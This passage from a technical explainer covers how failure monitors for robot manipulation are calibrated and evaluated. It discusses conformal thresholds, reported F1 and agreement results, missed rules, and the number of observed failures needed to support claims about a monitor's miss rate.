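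where *ε* is the threshold. The engineer can combine such conditions into rules about time, such as "the arm eventually grasps the block, and later puts it down". In one of their examples, the reference images show an object that the gripper isn't holding, and *ε* is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The condition holds for the first three frames and fails on the fourth, when the gripper has grasped the object.

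Taking a photograph is much easier than writing a formula for "grasped", but people or a simulator still have to label, frame by frame, when the condition is true so that the threshold *ε* can be set. Kapoor and colleagues choose *ε* in one of two ways. They either pick the value with the best F1 score on the labelled frames or use a version of conformal prediction that limits misses instead of false alarms. The second method takes the largest distance at which the condition was still true in each run and applies the usual conformal ranking to these distances. With a 10% target, it needs at least nine runs. In a new run under the same conditions, there is then at least a 90% chance that the monitor recognises the condition in every frame where it holds.

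In three simulated manipulation settings, the F1 scores were 0.96, 0.90 and 0.59, averaging 0.82 against 0.79 for the best rival. The lowest score was for pushing coloured blocks into matching boxes. On five recordings of real robots, the monitor agreed with the correct answer in 94% of frames and got the order of events right in four recordings. In the fifth, the network did not separate the phases of the task well enough. Five recordings are very few, and the correct answers came from the gripper's sensor, which couldn't supply them for a condition such as "the cup is full". The engineer still has to check that the network separates the scenes that matter, which it may not do even if the rule's images and logic are right.

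Reviewing generated rules one by one won't reveal missing rules. *RoboMATCH* (2026) reports a run in which a robot was packing objects into a box and the box moved as the arm withdrew. The monitor had no condition that covered movement of the box. In another run, the monitor detected that an object was slipping, but the robot spent its last 38 steps turning without placing the board it was holding. The engineer therefore has to look for missing responses as well as missing rules.

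### How many failures a test needs

Engineers have to test a switching rule whether it is hand-designed or learned. A monitor that misses a fraction *p* of failures will catch *n* independent failures in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this probability is 4.9%. So if a monitor catches all 300 failures in a test, an engineer can say with about 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. In general, a test of *n* failures with no misses shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 3/*n*.

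The next table gives the exact numbers. For the last column, one run in ten fails and each run takes two minutes.

| Claim about the miss rate | Failures needed, no misses | Failures needed, one miss | Robot time, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 10 hours |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 20 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 100 hours |

For the invented robot with ten tasks, supporting the 1% claim separately for each task would take about 1,000 hours, compared with 17 hours for calibration. Testing would therefore take far longer than the difference in time between writing thresholds by hand and calibrating them. It also takes longer as the policy improves. If only 2% of runs fail, collecting 300 failures would take 15,000 runs, or 500 hours, for a single task.

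Published tests on real robots are much smaller. RoboMonitor caught 15 out of 18, a miss rate of 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 41%. Its 40 trials without a false recovery show only that the false-recovery rate is probably below about 7% per trial.

Pooling the tasks saves time but supports a weaker claim. If the engineer collects 30 failures from each of ten tasks and the monitor catches all 300, its average miss rate across the ten tasks is probably below 1%. For any single task, the engineer can conclude only that the rate is probably below 10%.

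Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, as Zhou and colleagues did by taking objects out of the robot's hand. This makes nearly every run a useful test, so 300 failures would take about 10 hours instead of 100. But the result applies only to the kinds of failure the engineer thought of, and a monitor that always detects a missing cup may still miss a cracked one. Simulators can produce many failures with little effort, but they add uncertainty about whether real failures look the same.

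The approaches differ in how much of this testing they require after a change. A new hand-written rule for pouring tea can leave the plate-stacking rules untouched, so their old test results still apply. Retraining a detector that covers both tasks can change its scores on both, so the engineer has to test it again on stacking plates. Code-as-Monitor writes new programs as it runs, so test results for one program may not apply to the next. The engineer can instead reuse a program that has passed its tests, but that program won't adapt to a new scene.
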